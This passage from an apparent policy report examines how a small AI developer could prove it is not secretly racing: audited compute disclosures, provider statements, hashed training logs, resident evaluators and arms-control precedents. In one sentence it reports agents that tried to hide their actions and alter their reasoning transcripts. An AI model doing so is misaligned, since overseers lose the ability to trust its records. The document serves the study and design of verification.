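4. Can an honest company of 40 people afford the signal, and if not, what should an observer conclude from a refusal?
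5. How probable is the signal from each type, and what is the resulting likelihood ratio?
6. Would the cost still matter if the company grew tenfold, made a breakthrough or changed owners?
7. Is the observer seeing a complete answer, or only the part that the company chose to show?

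## Disclosing compute

A developer that opens its compute records can directly support two of the five claims: that it has no undeclared compute, and that it uses its declared compute as it says. Compute is easier to check than talent or ideas because it consists of chips, which somebody has to buy, house and power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

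Anthropic has begun to disclose how it uses compute. Its filing for a stock market listing broke down the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The company also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). Because this estimate covers only one week and the company measured it itself, it is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

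### The VCAD procedure

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed making such figures trustworthy through verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports what it used its compute for and an outside auditor checks the report. They designed it for frontier companies with huge and varied fleets of chips. They published it in a hurry and wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail.

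The company first builds a database that accounts for all the chip-hours it uses. Each entry gives the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research entry also includes the code and datasets. Because AI agents now start many jobs themselves, it also links to the agent that launched the job and to any jobs that followed from it. For inference (running a trained model to answer requests), the company records which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results were later used in training. It also keeps a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it.

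Next, the company converts its chip-hours to a single unit, such as H100-equivalents. If a newer chip does three times the useful work of an H100, an hour on it counts as three H100-hours. The company then uses AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities R&D from everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities R&D, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle, including spare chips and new racks that it has not yet switched on.

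Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented frontier company. The table compares their figures with invented figures for one quarter at the example company, which has a small non-frontier product.

| Use of compute | Dean and Larsen's example | Example company | Example company's chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, results not used in training | 19% | 12% | 531,000 |
| Serving customers, results later used in training | 2% | 0% | 0 |
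| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 1% | 44,000 |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 45% | 1,991,000 |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 30% | 1,327,000 |
| Idle | 7% | 12% | 531,000 |

Customer work that is later used in training also improves capabilities, so capabilities total 66% in Dean and Larsen's example. Their 4% for other R&D is about 6% of all R&D compute, close to the safety share Anthropic reported for one week in July.

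The company then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities R&D, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If the company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute it reported as outside capabilities R&D, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%. A small developer with fewer than 30 such projects can describe them all.

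Finally, a third-party auditor checks the disclosure, with whatever access the two sides have agreed.

Dean and Larsen think that a determined company could game the basic version of their scheme. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error around 6% even if the company tried hard to mislead. If this means 6% of all compute, a company with a million chips could be using 60,000 of them for something other than what it disclosed, which is about thirty times as many chips as the example company has in its whole cluster. For the example company, 6% is about 123 chips running all quarter. They could perform nearly 4 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model above the European Commission's rough threshold for general-purpose AI but far too few for a frontier model. The same percentage error is therefore much less alarming at a small developer, at least to an observer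 worried about large training runs.

### The cloud provider as a witness

A small developer that rents its chips has an advantage over a company that owns its data centres, because its provider already keeps a record of its compute. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example company pays its provider about $8.8 million a quarter. The invoices, which the provider produced for billing before anyone asked about racing, show how many chips the company rented and for how long.

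The developer could ask the provider to send a signed statement directly to observers. The statement should give the number and type of chips, the dates, the total hours and any other accounts linked to the developer or its founders. This would be little burden to an honest developer, but one that is racing covertly would need the provider to lie or would have to do its secret work elsewhere. Observers should check whether the provider has invested in the developer, since that would make its statement less reliable.

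Cloud companies can also learn something about a customer's work without reading the code. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist studied developers that split up or modify their workloads to avoid regulation, and derived a detection method from realistic assumptions about what providers can see. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that data centres restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a chatbot produces but not the much larger updates chips exchange when they train a model together. The example company's provider could divide its cluster into 16 such groups in any month when the company says it is not doing a large training run.

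A developer could also disclose electrical measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clip-on sensor to record the current supplied to a graphics chip during 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, idling and inference, and tested whether it would flag training as unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the model detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

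The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of the example company's 2,048 chips had its own sensor with the same error rate, the company would face about half a million false alarms a quarter, so somebody would have to find a way to combine the readings before acting on them. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which everyone would notice, but that a corrupt one can make the method fail silently, so an independent party should supervise the recording. Because the example company discloses that it does some training, a sensor that only detects training would be of little use to it, except on chips set aside for customers.

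More detailed evidence could come from the chips. Some AI processors can issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software they are running. In the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a vendor described using this feature to record what data and code a job used, where it ran and who ran it, with each record linked to the one before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that features built into chips could eventually give the most complete view of how companies use the chips, but warns of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges.

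Chip features are one of six largely independent layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Two others use devices attached from outside, one to read the traffic between chips and the other to measure quantities such as power. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. These three are the closest to ready. David (in Somerville) concluded in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026) that the technical tools were not yet ready to deploy.

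Most of this research assumes the cheater is a government with almost unlimited resources. A company of 40 people that rents its chips has far fewer ways to tamper with them, so tools too weak for a treaty may be good enough for a company like this. However, Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The example company barely fits that description, and a smaller one might escape notice.

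### Committing to training logs

A developer may be willing to show its training logs only if a dispute arises, perhaps a year later. By then, observers will wonder whether it has rewritten them. Cryptography offers a cheap solution. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. The procedure has four steps:

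1. At the end of each day, the company computes a fingerprint of every log entry and every saved state of its models.
2. It combines these into one fingerprint for the whole day and sends it to an outside party, which records the date.
3. Later, an auditor chooses some entries at random and asks to see them.
4. The auditor recomputes their fingerprints and checks that they fit the one on file for that day. The other entries stay secret.

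The match proves that the entries existed on that date and that nobody has altered them since, but they may have been false when the company wrote them.

An auditor can test a developer's claims about its training runs by repeating some of the work. Training moves in small steps from one saved state of a model to the next, so the auditor can load a saved state, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result agrees with the next saved state. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit included this kind of check in a proposal for enforcing limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they held, developers would keep enough information to prove which training run had produced it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock.

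Different kinds of chips round numbers differently, so even an honest developer's training run may not match when rerun on another kind. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* solved this problem for small models in 2024 by computing at higher precision and having the trainer share some of its rounding decisions. It reproduced training exactly across three kinds of Nvidia chip, but its largest language model had only 117 million parameters, the numbers a model learns. Today's models often have thousands of times as many.

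Scher and Thiergart use reruns as part of "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did, a verifier reruns a sample of the entries to confirm them, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The verifier needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival states, but a small developer and an auditor could more easily agree on one, perhaps a locked-down part of the same cloud.

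The costs are modest. Rerunning 1% of the example company's computing for the quarter would take about 44,000 chip-hours, or $88,000 at the assumed rent. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a saved state with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly a terabyte, so storing a hundred would cost about $2,000 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. The daily fingerprints cost practically nothing, but the developer should start making them before anyone suspects it, because it can't backdate them.

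### What the example company's total rules out

Once observers accept the size of the cluster, they can calculate an upper limit on what it did. The calculation for one quarter is:

2,048 chips × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours

4.4 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second × 40% ≈ 6.4 × 10^24 operations

That is about one-sixteenth of 10^26 operations, the American threshold. The calculation assumes every chip was busy all quarter, so the company can't have done more unless the other assumptions are wrong. An observer should question two of them. The 40% is a typical efficiency for large training runs, but a skilled team may do better. The 10^15 operations a second is roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, but the chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers.

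| Assumption | Operations in 90 days | 10^26 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% of peak speed | 6.4 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 8-bit numbers, 40% of peak speed | 1.3 × 10^25 | 8 |
| 16-bit numbers, 100% of peak speed | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 8-bit numbers, 100% of peak speed | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3 |

No real training run reaches the last two rows, so the company could not have trained a model with 10^26 operations on this cluster in a quarter under any assumption. The claim is much weaker for 10^25 operations, the European threshold for systemic risk. At 40% efficiency, the company stays below that threshold with 16-bit numbers but passes it with 8-bit ones. It would also pass the threshold by continuing the same run into the next quarter, so observers need an unbroken series of quarterly disclosures.

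The limit applies to a model that the company trains from scratch. A company that downloads somebody else's open model benefits from all the compute used to train it, and can use its own 6.4 × 10^24 operations to improve it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that the same amount of compute improves capability more in some kinds of training than in others, and that the extra training that teaches a model to reason is probably especially efficient. A useful disclosure therefore names the models the company started from and gives the amount of compute it added to each.

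Better algorithms also weaken the limit over time. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the company could match today's 10^26-operation models with one quarter's compute in about eighteen months. At a threefold gain, it would take two and a half years. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the leaders can stay ahead because every developer gets more performance out of its compute, and the largest developers have the most compute. The company should therefore compare its disclosed total with what recent leading models needed, and update the comparison at least once a year.

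Small experiments are even harder to rule out. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would probably not hold back such innovation. A low compute total therefore can't rule out secret transfers.

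### The completeness problem

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) separates the task of checking the compute that auditors can see from the task of ruling out any other compute. Baker and colleagues make a similar division. The methods described so far help only with the first task.

There is plenty of capacity for a hidden second cluster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Outside researchers estimate how much compute individual developers use, but the survey in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers only five of the largest, and nobody publishes such estimates for companies with 40 employees.

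| Where other compute might be | What the developer can offer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Other cloud providers | Audited accounts of everything it paid for | Capacity that somebody else paid for |
| Subsidiaries, investors and the founders' other companies | A full list of affiliates, with a signed statement from each | Relationships that nobody put in writing |
| Partners' machines | Partnership contracts and the partner's log of joint projects | Informal favours |
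| Bought-in AI services | Usage statements from each vendor | AI work that contractors do on its behalf |

Financial accounts are probably the best place to start. A training run of 10^26 operations within one quarter would take about 32,000 chips at the efficiency assumed here, which would cost roughly $139 million to rent. The example company spends less than a tenth of that on compute, and perhaps $3 million a quarter on salaries. Its accountants could not overlook an extra $139 million, but they could easily miss the rental of 200 chips, which would cost under $900,000 and might be recorded under another heading. Audited accounts are therefore strong evidence against a hidden frontier run but weak evidence against hidden experiments. They also omit anything an investor provides for free, so the declaration should list donated compute and cloud credits.

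Bought-in AI services have become a larger gap in compute disclosures as AI does more research. A developer can pay to use another company's model to write code, design experiments and analyse results, and none of that work appears in its own chip-hours. Lifland mentions this problem even for frontier companies. A small developer can report how much it spent with each vendor, what it used the models for and how much text they processed, and ask the vendors to confirm the amounts. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) designed a system that detects overbilling and other cheating by AI services. It audits a small fraction of requests and slowed the service by less than 1%. They meant it to protect customers, but observers who rely on vendors' figures need the same assurance.

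Dean and Larsen note that a company can mislead people about outside compute and how it classifies its work without anyone explicitly lying. They recommend that each disclosure directly state that the company is not doing either. The example company might write, "Neither the company nor any affiliate used, borrowed or paid for AI compute beyond the amounts listed here."

A compute disclosure is stronger evidence when it is more complete. A racing company that does its secret work elsewhere can easily produce a provider's statement about its official cluster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of benign companies and 80% of racing ones would produce one. An observer who starts with a 20% suspicion that the company is racing would then lower it only to about 17%. If the company adds audited accounts, statements from affiliates and vendor records, perhaps 90% of benign companies and 20%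 of racing ones could provide all of these, and the suspicion would fall to about 5%.

### South Africa and Iraq

Arms inspectors have faced the completeness problem for decades, and two governments that had given up their weapons met with opposite reactions.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of its nuclear material without mentioning that it had ever made weapons. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament and offered the agency's inspectors full access to its sites and records. The inspectors studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant, worked out how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. They also interviewed people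 who had worked on the programme and visited sites that were not on the original list. The two figures differed, but within the normal uncertainty for such records, and the agency reported that it had found no sign of missing material.

In November 2002, the UN Security Council demanded a full account of Iraq's weapons programmes. A month later, under threat of war, Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which stated that it had no banned weapons left. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, said that much of the material repeated earlier reports and left old questions open, including what had happened to Iraq's anthrax and nerve agents. Iraq replied that it had destroyed them in 1991, but it had done so without inspectors present and had few documents to prove it. It had also denied having a biological weapons programme at all until 1995. After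 the American-led invasion in 2003, investigators searched the country and found no stockpiles, so Iraq's central claim had been true.

The main difference between the two declarations was what inspectors could check them against. South Africa's plant had kept routine records as it operated, and inspectors could check these against one another and against the uranium they measured. Iraq submitted 12,000 pages, but these could not make up for the missing records of what it had destroyed. South Africa had shredded most of its weapon-design documents before the announcement, but inspectors could still account for the uranium. A developer may likewise be able to keep its model designs secret if it can account for its chip-hours.

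Politics also mattered. De Klerk's government was ending apartheid and wanted to rejoin the world economy, so its change of course was easy to believe. The American government deeply distrusted Saddam Hussein and might not have accepted even excellent records. Good records can persuade some observers, but not all of them.

The example company should preserve the logs of abandoned projects and have a witness present when it deletes a model or gives up a cluster. Suppose it cancels a large training run and deletes the logs to save storage. If a former employee mentions the run a year later, the company will have a true explanation but no evidence to support it, as Iraq did. It should also correct mistakes in its declarations before others find them, since one false declaration makes later ones harder to believe.

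*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons to show the danger of escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. False alarms will destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every anomaly as cheating, but developers can cheat safely if it dismisses them all as malfunctions. The article recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing on a sequence of increasingly thorough investigations that ends by attributing the anomaly to either error or malice. Agreeing on this sequence matters more for a small developer than for a large one, because a small developer may not survive several months of suspicion over a faulty log.

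### What disclosure costs

The full VCAD database lists who at the company is working on what, with which data and how much compute. Only the auditor needs to see it, but even the published percentages can be revealing. If the example company's share for capabilities R&D jumps from 45% to 70% in one fortnight, competitors can guess that it has started an important training run. The company could show the auditor the figures immediately and publish them three months later. Competitors would learn less, but observers who rely on the public version would also get a later warning if the company changed course.

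Staff time is a bigger burden for a small company than for a large one. Two engineers spending a year building and running the logging system would take up 5% of the example company's workforce and cost perhaps $600,000. Small developers can save effort by using their provider's records and ordinary job-scheduling software, which already cover most of what VCAD requires. A company with one type of chip can also skip the conversion to a common unit.

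Classification may cause the most arguments. Suppose the example company's safety team trains a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it less likely to do something harmful but also more useful. Dean and Larsen's rule counts this work as capabilities R&D, so a company that applies the rule honestly will report a higher capabilities figure than a careless one doing the same work. If an auditor reclassified a third of the example company's 30% for other R&D as capabilities R&D, the capabilities share would rise from 45% to 55%. The company would do better to publish that range from the start than to defend a single number.

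Westover and Sheffield observe that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They reject it for large companies because it would give them no reason to shift compute towards safety or serving the public, but a small developer may still find it attractive. If the example company labels its entire R&D budget as capabilities work, its total is still far below 10^26 operations, and nobody has to argue about which work counts. The company gets no credit for its safety research, but this matters only if it wants to show what kind of company it is as well as how much training it could have done.

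The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests publishing the code and results from all compute that a company labels as safety research, with a few exceptions that auditors approve. Nobody then has to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its capabilities would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. That is a serious loss for a racing developer, but a benign one gives up only what it would have preferred to keep private. The AI Futures Project admits that researchers might avoid using their company's best methods in work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant. It proposes starting with about 5% of compute, which is small enough that little would go wrong if the company spent all of it on capabilities. For the example company, 5% is about 220,000 chip-hours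 a quarter, or 102 chips running continuously.

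## Admitting inspectors and resident evaluators

An outsider who spends time in a company's office may learn things that compute records can't show, such as which model its engineers use every day or what its founders discuss with investors. Access ranges from a guided tour to a desk for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with employee-like access.

### Four forms of access

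On a guided tour, the company chooses the day, the route and the speakers. Visitors can see whether the office matches the claimed headcount, but a developer racing covertly would still pass if it closed a few laptops. The tour might take five staff-days, or $6,000 at the example company's assumed salaries.

A scoped visit begins with an agreed list of questions. Inspectors then spend perhaps a week reading records and interviewing staff. Small size helps an honest company here because a hidden project would be easier to detect. Suppose six of the example company's 40 employees know about a hidden project. If inspectors pick ten people at random, there is an 85% chance that at least one of them knows. With six insiders at a company of 4,000, the chance would be about 1.5%. Inspectors could also interview all 40 employees in a week. To pass, a racing developer would need its insiders to tell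 the same false story and its records to match, or it would have to keep the insiders off the payroll. Four inspectors at an assumed $3,000 a day, plus 30 staff-days, would cost about $100,000.

A recurring audit repeats such visits and checks each set of records against the last, so a racing developer has to keep its story consistent for years, even as staff leave. A company that knows the dates can schedule its secret work between visits. If four visits a year fall on random days, there is an 86% chance that at least one falls within a 143-day training run, the time the example company would need for 10^25 operations. For a 30-day run, the chance is only 29%. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing a run in progress on each visit, the chance of catching the 143-day run drops to 58%. Four visits would cost about $400,000 a year.

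An embedded evaluator reads the same internal messages as the staff and would probably notice if engineers relied on an undeclared model. A developer racing covertly would need separate staff and chips, both hidden from the evaluator. One full-time evaluator, including the time staff spend helping them, might cost $550,000 a year, or about 5% of the example company's payroll.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each form supports the five claims.

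| Claim | Guided tour | Scoped visit | Recurring audit | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No undeclared compute | None | Some, from accounts and interviews | Some, from an unbroken series of accounts | Some, from daily contact with staff |
| Declared compute used as stated | None | Good for the period checked | Good | Good |
| No hidden model far ahead | Very little | Some | Some | Good |
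| No secret transfers | None | Very little | Very little | Some |
| Others would see a change in time | None | None | Depends on the interval | Good while access lasts |

Even an embedded evaluator gives weak evidence about secret transfers, because a founder can explain an algorithm over dinner.

### What companies have agreed to so far

The largest developers began to accept resident evaluators in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for other companies. The evaluators' job is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. By November, he had made resident evaluators one of five principles for a proposed law.

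Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also work as evaluators. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. At the example company, a team of that size would mean one visitor for every seven employees.

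An evaluator may have access but lack competence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"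 crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The outside auditor judges whether the safety controls work, so a company with excellent controls could pass while racing in secret.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published the day before the signing, calls for auditors inside the labs. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead author, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that companies often run their models internally without the safeguards they put on public versions, and that published tests may not reflect how the companies use them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, also reported that Chan's colleague Sam Manning said AI agents in one incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called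 the AI tools that investigators used to review the records "super, super unreliable". An inspector at the example company should therefore read a sample of the logs in person and compare it with the cloud provider's records, which the company's agents cannot edit.

Auditors also need a way to state how thorough an audit was. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Covert racing involves deception, so passing an AAL-1 audit would do little to rebut an accusation of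 it. Reaching a high level should be easier for a company with 40 employees and one cluster than for one with thousands of employees and dozens of data centres, though nobody seems to have tried.

Small developers have few options. The accord concerns companies that train and deploy frontier models, and no public programme appears to offer embedded evaluators to firms of 40 people. Small developers can buy a SOC 2 report on their security controls or certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, but they decide which parts of their business these cover, so they can leave out a secret project. Five small developers could instead share an evaluator who spends one day a week at each, and each would pay about $110,000 a year. All five would have to be comfortable with one person knowing the secrets of five possible competitors.

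### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. Industrial plants there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which change had the largest effect.

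The example company could copy this whole arrangement. It would pay a year's fees into a fund before anyone chose an inspector. The company would then remove anyone with a stake in a competitor from a list of qualified people, and the suspicious party would choose from those who remained. A second inspector would later repeat a few of the checks.

Both money and friendship can bias an evaluator. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because of friendships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally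 count as conflicted. The problem may be worse for a startup whose founders recently left a large lab, since they probably know many of the qualified evaluators. The company could publish a list of such ties and pair a technical evaluator with an accountant from outside the field.

Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. That seems right as a criticism of METR's power to restrain Anthropic, but withdrawal does less damage to a signal, provided observers hear about it. Suppose the example company's evaluator publishes one sentence each month confirming that its access has not changed. If the company removes the evaluator, the next month's sentence will be missing, and rivals will have a warning within weeks.

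Inspectors should give short notice, because a company can stop a job on a rented cluster in minutes and spend the next day removing evidence, although it can't change the provider's invoices. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors investigating an accusation need to give the host country only 12 hours' notice before they arrive. A small developer could agree to similar notice for a few visits a year and longer notice for routine ones.

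Inspectors should also be able to interview any employee without a manager present. Employment contracts usually forbid staff to discuss confidential work, so the company has to waive that restriction in writing for these interviews and promise not to ask what anyone said. Inspectors should have the same access to contractors and recent former employees, because a developer that is racing covertly would prefer to assign secret work to people inspectors can't interview.

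The right to publish has caused the most trouble. According to Сизов, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic had broader power over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which it could redact any information that was not already public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

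That assessment shows why outsiders want to read more than a company's own summary. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's calculation that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers would have learned more from "roughly twofold".

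Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell a careful evaluator from one who is too friendly with the company. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where assessment has no settled methods and depends heavily on judgement. Covert racing raises simpler questions. An inspector could report that the largest training run on the example company's cluster used 4 × 10^24 operations, and that the best internal model scored two points above the public one on an agreed test. Neither figure would reveal to a competitor how to build anything, so the company would have little excuse for redacting them.

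### When inspectors learn too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that a trade-off between transparency and security keeps states in costly arms races that an agreement could spare them. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but the same access may show a rival where the host is weak. If any access that would catch cheating also exposes the host, no agreement is possible, even between states that would both keep it. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that those rivalries account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Iraq's fear of inspectors had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

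A small developer faces the same trade-off over its trade secrets. In the earlier example, trust is worth $10 million to either type of company, an audit costs $1 million in fees and staff time, and discovery would cost a racing company $38 million. The example here adds a secret algorithm that would cost a benign company $40 million if it leaked. For the racing company, the table includes only the risk of discovery. All the numbers are invented.

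| Terms of access | Chance of finding a hidden project | Chance of a leak | Expected cost if benign | Expected cost if racing | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 50% | 30% | $13 million | $20 million | Neither |
| Some secrets shielded | 40% | 5% | $3 million | $16.2 million | Only the benign company |
| Most things shielded | 20% | 1% | $1.4 million | $8.6 million | Both |

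An observer who demands unrestricted access will drive away honest companies as well as racing ones, and will learn nothing from a refusal. Secrets can leak even when the inspector acts in good faith, because an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

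Managed access is meant to achieve the middle row of the table, through inspection rules that let a visitor check one agreed fact while the host protects other secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a well-developed version. A host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

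Brazil used a similar arrangement at its uranium enrichment plant in Resende. In 2004 it refused to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency look at its centrifuges, which it kept behind panels to protect their design. After several months, the two sides agreed that inspectors would see more of the surrounding pipes and valves while the centrifuges stayed hidden. The agency could then account for the uranium that entered and left the plant without learning how the centrifuges worked.

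At the example company, the inspector and an engineer could together write a short program that reads all the job records and prints only the total operations, the size of the largest run and the best score of any internal model. The inspector would then pick ten jobs and read their code in a locked room, on a computer that stays in the building. The company could cover the parts that contain its secret algorithm, but it would have to find another way to explain any job whose size didn't fit its description. If it covered most of the code, or chose the ten jobs itself, the arrangement would belong in the bottom row of the table.

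### What happened when rivals let each other in

Four cases from the end of the Cold War show how much the result depends on what visitors are able to check.

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its underground nuclear explosions. A 1974 treaty limited tests to 150 kilotons, but the American government suspected the Soviets of exceeding that limit, and the two sides disagreed about how to measure explosions. The Soviets preferred seismic recordings from a distance, while the Americans wanted to put a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the explosion's power can be calculated from how quickly the cable gets shorter.

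The Joint Verification Experiment tried both methods, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Press reports gave cable measurements of about 115 to 122 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, and the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström got a similar figure from distant recordings. The similar results helped settle an argument about geology. American analysts had tended to overestimate the size of Soviet tests because the hard rock at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves so well. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force that December. The protocol also provided for devices to keep the visitors' equipment from recording signals that might reveal a bomb's design.

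Brundage names this experiment as an inspiration for pilots in AI, and a small developer could run a cheap one. It would hide a harmless training run on 64 of its chips, tell inspectors that there may or may not be something to find, and see whether they find it. If the inspectors found seven of ten such runs, observers would have a rough estimate of the detection rate, on which the audit's value depends. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 93%.

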